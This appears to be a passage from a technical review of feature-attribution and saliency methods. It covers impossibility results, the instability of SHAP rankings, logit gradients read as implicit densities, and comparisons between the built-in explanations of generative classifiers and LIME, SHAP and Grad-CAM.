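In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) asked whether a feature's score reveals how the output would respond to a change in that feature. They studied methods that are complete and linear, such as Integrated Gradients and SHAP. A method is complete if its scores add up to the output minus the average output over the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function.

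With a single feature, completeness leaves no freedom, because the score has to be S(x) minus S at the baseline. Here are four models, with an input of 2 and a baseline of 0:

| Model | Score | Effect of raising x slightly |
|---|---|---|
| x/2 | 1 | Output rises |
| min(x, 1) | 1 | No change |
| Rises to 2 at x = 1, then falls to 1 at x = 2 and keeps falling | 1 | Output falls |
| Distance from x to 1 | 0 | Output rises |

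The first three models have the same score but respond in three different ways, while the last has a score of zero despite being sensitive to x. The general proof exploits the same freedom. A flexible network can behave in any way near the input, and its behaviour far away can then be chosen to give the feature any score at all. Every rule for inferring local behaviour from such a score therefore satisfies

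specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

For example, a rule that has at least an 80% chance of detecting each sensitive model must also have at least an 80% chance of a false alarm on some insensitive model, so guessing without the score would do equally well.

This statement is about the worst case, and trained networks might behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues also consider the simple models axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a standard Gaussian. They state that at x = 1 the sign of the score disagrees with the sign of the slope for 25% to 50% of the models. The proposition as printed seems to lack the condition that the baseline values of x average zero. If n is 2 and the baseline is −0.8 or 0.8 with equal probability, the signs disagree for 31% of the models. But if the baseline is always 0.8, which also fits the printed conditions, they disagree for only 2%. Evidently, a baseline close to the input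 can make the scores much more reliable in this case.

#### Results on trained networks

They also tested five tabular and three image datasets, training ten networks on each and explaining 20 examples per network. To measure a feature's actual effect, they varied only that feature by up to 10% of its range in either direction and recorded the output. They checked whether the attribution scores could predict both which direction raised the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature.

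SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient maps of several noisy copies of the input) sometimes did much better on the tabular data. On images, every method performed close to random guessing.

The image result is limited evidence against heatmaps because the experiment treated single pixels as features and sampled ten at a time, whereas people usually read a heatmap by its larger regions. A map could be useless for predicting the effect of one pixel and still correctly show that the network relied on a bird's head.

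As a remedy, Bilodeau and colleagues propose defining the question exactly, then changing the input many times and observing the output. In their example, about 20,000 evaluations are enough to detect with over 90% probability whether a network is sensitive to a ten-pixel watermark. The number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels considered together.

Like SHAP values, weights of evidence don't show how a prediction would change if a feature changed, even though they add up exactly. Suppose a feature follows a Gaussian with mean 1 in one class and −1 in the other, both with unit variance. At x = 0 its weight of evidence is zero, but raising x by 0.1 raises the log odds by 0.2. In this case the weight has a known formula, 2x, so a reader can calculate it for a different input. A flow has no formula this simple for a pixel.

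### When two features carry the same information

Another impossibility result, proved in *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026), is that if features are strongly related, no ranking of them can be faithful to each model, stable when the model is retrained, and complete at the same time. "Complete" here means that the ranking has no ties, not that the scores add up.

To see the core of the proof, suppose that a loan applicant's income and debt-to-income ratio predict default equally well. One training run might produce a model that relies mostly on income, and another an equally accurate model that relies mostly on the ratio. A faithful ranking puts income first for one model and the ratio first for the other, so it isn't stable.

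This is common in practice. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They recommend averaging the SHAP scores of at least 25 models and accepting ties between interchangeable features. They don't blame SHAP, which correctly computes the Shapley values of each model. If the question is why one particular model rejected an applicant, an explanation that changes with the model may be exactly right. (They also summarize Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem as showing that completeness and linearity can't coexist, which is mistaken, because SHAP has both.)

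Some generative classifiers avoid this instability. Naive Bayes estimates each word's frequency separately, so two words with the same frequencies get the same weight every time it is trained. The ranking is stable and has a tie, as the theorem allows. However, naive Bayes double counts evidence from related words because it treats them as independent. A deep flow doesn't guarantee stable explanations, since two training runs can produce different densities, so it would be worth measuring how much its heatmaps change between runs.

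### The density inside an ordinary classifier

Gradient maps of logits have a more basic problem, which is also the most interesting link between post-hoc attribution and generative models. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, start from the fact that adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. The number can be different for every image. For any function g(x), the logits

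f̃_i(x) = f_i(x) + g(x)

give exactly the same predictions as the original logits f_i(x). But the gradient of each logit changes by the gradient of g, which can be anything.

Suppose an image has two pixels, the logit for "cat" is 2x₁, and the logit for "dog" is −2x₁. Only the first pixel affects the prediction, and the gradient of the cat logit is (2, 0). If we add 10x₂ to both logits, the gradient becomes (2, 10), so a gradient map highlights the second pixel even though it still doesn't affect the prediction.

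Subtracting the two logits removes g, and the gradient of the difference is (4, 0) in both cases. The same remedy works for the IB-INN's heatmaps. The gradient of the loss is also unaffected by g, but adding a tiny, rapidly oscillating function to the loss could change the gradient enormously while barely changing the loss itself.

#### Reading logits as log densities

If logit gradients can be arbitrary, why do they often look sensible? Srinivas and Fleuret's answer is that a classifier's logits also define a density over images:

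p(x, y = i) = exp(f_i(x)) / Z

Z is a constant that makes the total probability one. Applying Bayes' rule to this density recovers the classifier's usual probabilities. With equally common classes, the gradient of a logit is the gradient of log p(x|y = i), because Z doesn't depend on x. Every ordinary classifier therefore contains an implicit generative model, though training doesn't require this model to describe the inputs well. Adding the same function g(x) to every logit changes the implicit density but not the posterior.

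Their hypothesis is that gradient maps look sensible when the implicit density happens to resemble the real distribution of images. To test it, they trained classifiers with an extra loss called score matching, which pulls the gradients of the implicit log density towards those of the data's. Up to a constant, it is the average over the training images of

trace(∇² log p(x)) + ½ ‖∇ log p(x)‖²

The first term is small when the log density curves downwards around real images, and the second is small when the log density is level there. Minimizing both encourages the density to peak at real images. They also trained one network to do the opposite, which they called anti-score-matching, and another with only a penalty on large gradients.

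All the networks had 18 layers and classified CIFAR-100 images. To judge the implicit densities, Srinivas and Fleuret generated images by starting from random inputs and repeatedly adjusting them to raise the logit of a class. The last column shows how often a separately trained classifier assigned the images to the correct class.

| Training | Accuracy | Generated images identified |
|---|---|---|
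| Ordinary | 78.0% | 59.5% |
| Score matching | 72.2% | 72.8% |
| Gradient penalty | 76.6% | 80.1% |
| Anti-score-matching | 74.9% | 16.4% |

They then set the pixels with the smallest gradients to the average colour and measured how well each network still classified the images. The networks with score matching or the gradient penalty did best and their gradient maps looked clearer, while the one with anti-score-matching did worst. This supports the hypothesis but doesn't prove it, because the gradient penalty worked at least as well as score matching without being designed to model a density. The networks' smoothness could therefore be part of the explanation.

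#### What a clear map may be showing

Srinivas and Fleuret also used the gradients of all four networks to identify pixels that were not needed for the ordinary network's predictions. The gradients of the score-matched and gradient-penalized networks worked better for this than the ordinary network's own gradients.

If another network's map scores better than the network's own, the score may depend more on where objects usually are than on how this network decides. Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that logit gradients reveal the implicit density instead of the decision, and they advise against using them to explain discriminative networks. They also recommend that deletion tests measure probabilities or accuracy, because a change in a logit includes any change in g.

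Good saliency maps may therefore already depend on generative structure, which is a reason to train for that structure deliberately, as generative classifiers do. The fall in accuracy from 78.0% to 72.2% resembles the accuracy that IB-INNs lose when they learn better densities. In a generative classifier, the data also determine g, which is arbitrary in an ordinary classifier, because training penalizes a wrong g.

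But a good density doesn't turn a likelihood gradient into an explanation of the decision. For any model,

∇ log p(x|y) = ∇ log p(y|x) + ∇ log p(x)

The decision depends only on the posterior. The last term shows how to make the image more ordinary, and it could easily dominate the map because the class accounts for little of an image's likelihood. Comparing two classes removes this term as well.

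### Two direct comparisons

Two papers compare built-in explanations directly with post-hoc methods. Hvilshøj and colleagues made heatmaps by subtracting a photograph from its ECINN counterfactual, so the pixels that changed most are the brightest. They compared these maps with those from Integrated Gradients, two approximations of SHAP, and DeepLift, which compares the network's response to an image with its response to a neutral reference. The classifiers were IB-INNs that detected smiles, high cheekbones, lipstick or heavy makeup.

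ECINN's maps concentrated on the relevant parts of the face, while the other maps were scattered across the whole image. Hvilshøj and colleagues concluded by eye that their maps were more coherent and more faithful. But Adebayo and colleagues' tests show that visual judgements can mislead. The difference between two realistic faces will look coherent almost regardless of how the classifier works. A scattered map could also be accurate, because a network that adversaries can fool with barely visible changes is sensitive to scattered pixels.

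The same paper comes close to comparing a generative classifier with a discriminative one explained post hoc. Hvilshøj and colleagues trained Inception-V3 networks on the same four tasks and applied the four post-hoc methods to them. The resulting maps were less noisy than those for the IB-INNs and partly matched the areas that ECINN highlighted. The researchers suspect that post-hoc methods work worse on invertible networks because these networks lack ReLU units on the main path. ReLU units set negative values to zero, which may filter noise out of the gradients.

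Much of ECINN's advantage may therefore come from testing the other methods on a network that doesn't suit them. The two kinds of classifier were similarly accurate. The IB-INN had error rates of 7.4% for smiles and 4.9% for lipstick, and the Inception networks had 6.6% and 5.7%. But the Inception networks received larger images, and the comparison was again by eye, so it can't show which approach explains its classifier better.

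#### Token scores against LIME and SHAP

The other comparison has numbers. *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* scores its token-wise mutual information, which measures how much a class raises the probability of each image token, against LIME and SHAP:

| Classifier | Test | LIME | SHAP | Token-wise mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | Insertion (higher is better) | 0.979 | 0.853 | 0.845 |
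| Before fine-tuning | Deletion (lower is better) | 0.192 | 0.432 | 0.346 |
| After fine-tuning | Insertion (higher is better) | 0.939 | 0.902 | 0.944 |
| After fine-tuning | Deletion (lower is better) | 0.614 | 0.746 | 0.605 |

LIME clearly outperformed the built-in scores on the base model. After fine-tuning, the built-in scores were better by 0.005 and 0.009, which are small margins to rely on without a measure of uncertainty. Fine-tuning also made the deletion score of Chen and colleagues' method much worse, raising it from 0.346 to 0.605, although they write that fine-tuning improves explainability. Their method overtook LIME because LIME's score rose even more.

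In this test, Chen and colleagues calculated the log-likelihood of every token under every class once, then simulated deletion by leaving terms out of the sum while keeping the images intact. This avoids strange-looking images with holes in them. However, the remaining terms were still calculated with the "deleted" tokens present in the coarser grids, so the test measures how the terms add up, not what the model would do without part of the image.

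LIME and SHAP worked with the same sums, using 5,000 simulated deletions each. Both therefore summarized the generative model's own likelihoods, and the comparison was between different ways of ranking the same terms.

LIME might do better because it fits the final probability of the correct class, so it can reflect which other classes are still plausible. Suppose the coarser grids leave "heron", "goose" and "car" equally likely, and other tokens later rule out "car". One token has a probability of 0.4 under "heron", 0.4 under "goose" and 0.01 under "car". Another has probabilities of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.3. The mutual information with "heron" is 0.39 for the first token and 0.25 for the second, so the first ranks higher. But only the second helps to distinguish a heron from a goose, with a log likelihood ratio of 1.10. The contrastive version of the built-in score might also do better for this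 reason, but Chen and colleagues don't report a score for it.

A fair comparison would need a generative and a discriminative classifier with similar accuracy, each with its own best explanations, and images in which researchers know which information is relevant. FakeMNIST, where only ten pixels can reveal the label, would be a simple place to start.

### The last step and the network before it

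The best argument for built-in explanations is that they report the last step of the decision exactly. Someone with an IB-INN's latent code and class means can recompute the log odds between "tabby cat" and "tiger cat" and get the same answer as the model, without choosing a baseline or fitting a linear approximation. LIME can't provide this exactness because its linear model only approximates the network.

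But comparing distances is only the last step, and a small part of the IB-INN's computation. The harder part is mapping the photograph to a code, which the deep network does first, and the distances don't explain which features of the photograph determined the code's position. Using gradients to trace the code back to the pixels has the same problems as post-hoc attribution. Running the flow backwards usefully shows which image corresponds to a different code, but it doesn't explain how the network computes either code.

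An exact last step isn't special to generative classifiers either. Mackowiak and colleagues contrast their heatmaps with Grad-CAM, which they describe as showing influential regions, whereas theirs decompose the output itself. For a ResNet, this contrast largely disappears, because Grad-CAM at the last layer can give the exact split over cells described earlier. If w_k is the weight of feature map k in the final linear layer, the gradient of the logit is w_k/49 in every cell of that map. Before it removes negative values, Grad-CAM therefore gives cell c the score

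Σ_k (w_k / 49) · A_{k,c}

where A_{k,c} is the value of feature map k in that cell. These scores add up to the logit, apart from a constant, as long as the negative values stay in. The difference between the maps of two classes is therefore comparable to the IB-INN's pairwise heatmap.

Mackowiak and colleagues concede that other algorithms can produce similar results for discriminative networks. Discriminative networks can also have explanations built into their design. HiT, a transformer classifier described in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), produces its own map of which image patches matter. These maps changed considerably under Adebayo and colleagues' weight randomization test.

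### Do the explanations help people?

The main evidence for built-in explanations doesn't include tests with users. Mackowiak and colleagues relied on example images in their main text, Hvilshøj and colleagues themselves judged the heatmaps, and Chen and colleagues used automatic scores.

The two user studies described earlier tested related explanations. Sixt and colleagues studied counterfactuals, and Alvarez-Melis and colleagues studied weights of evidence. Neither study compared these explanations with saliency maps.

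A useful study would give some people an IB-INN with its pairwise heatmaps and others an equally accurate ResNet with Grad-CAM differences, then ask both groups to predict how the classifier they were given would label altered images. This would test whether people had learned something true about the classifier.
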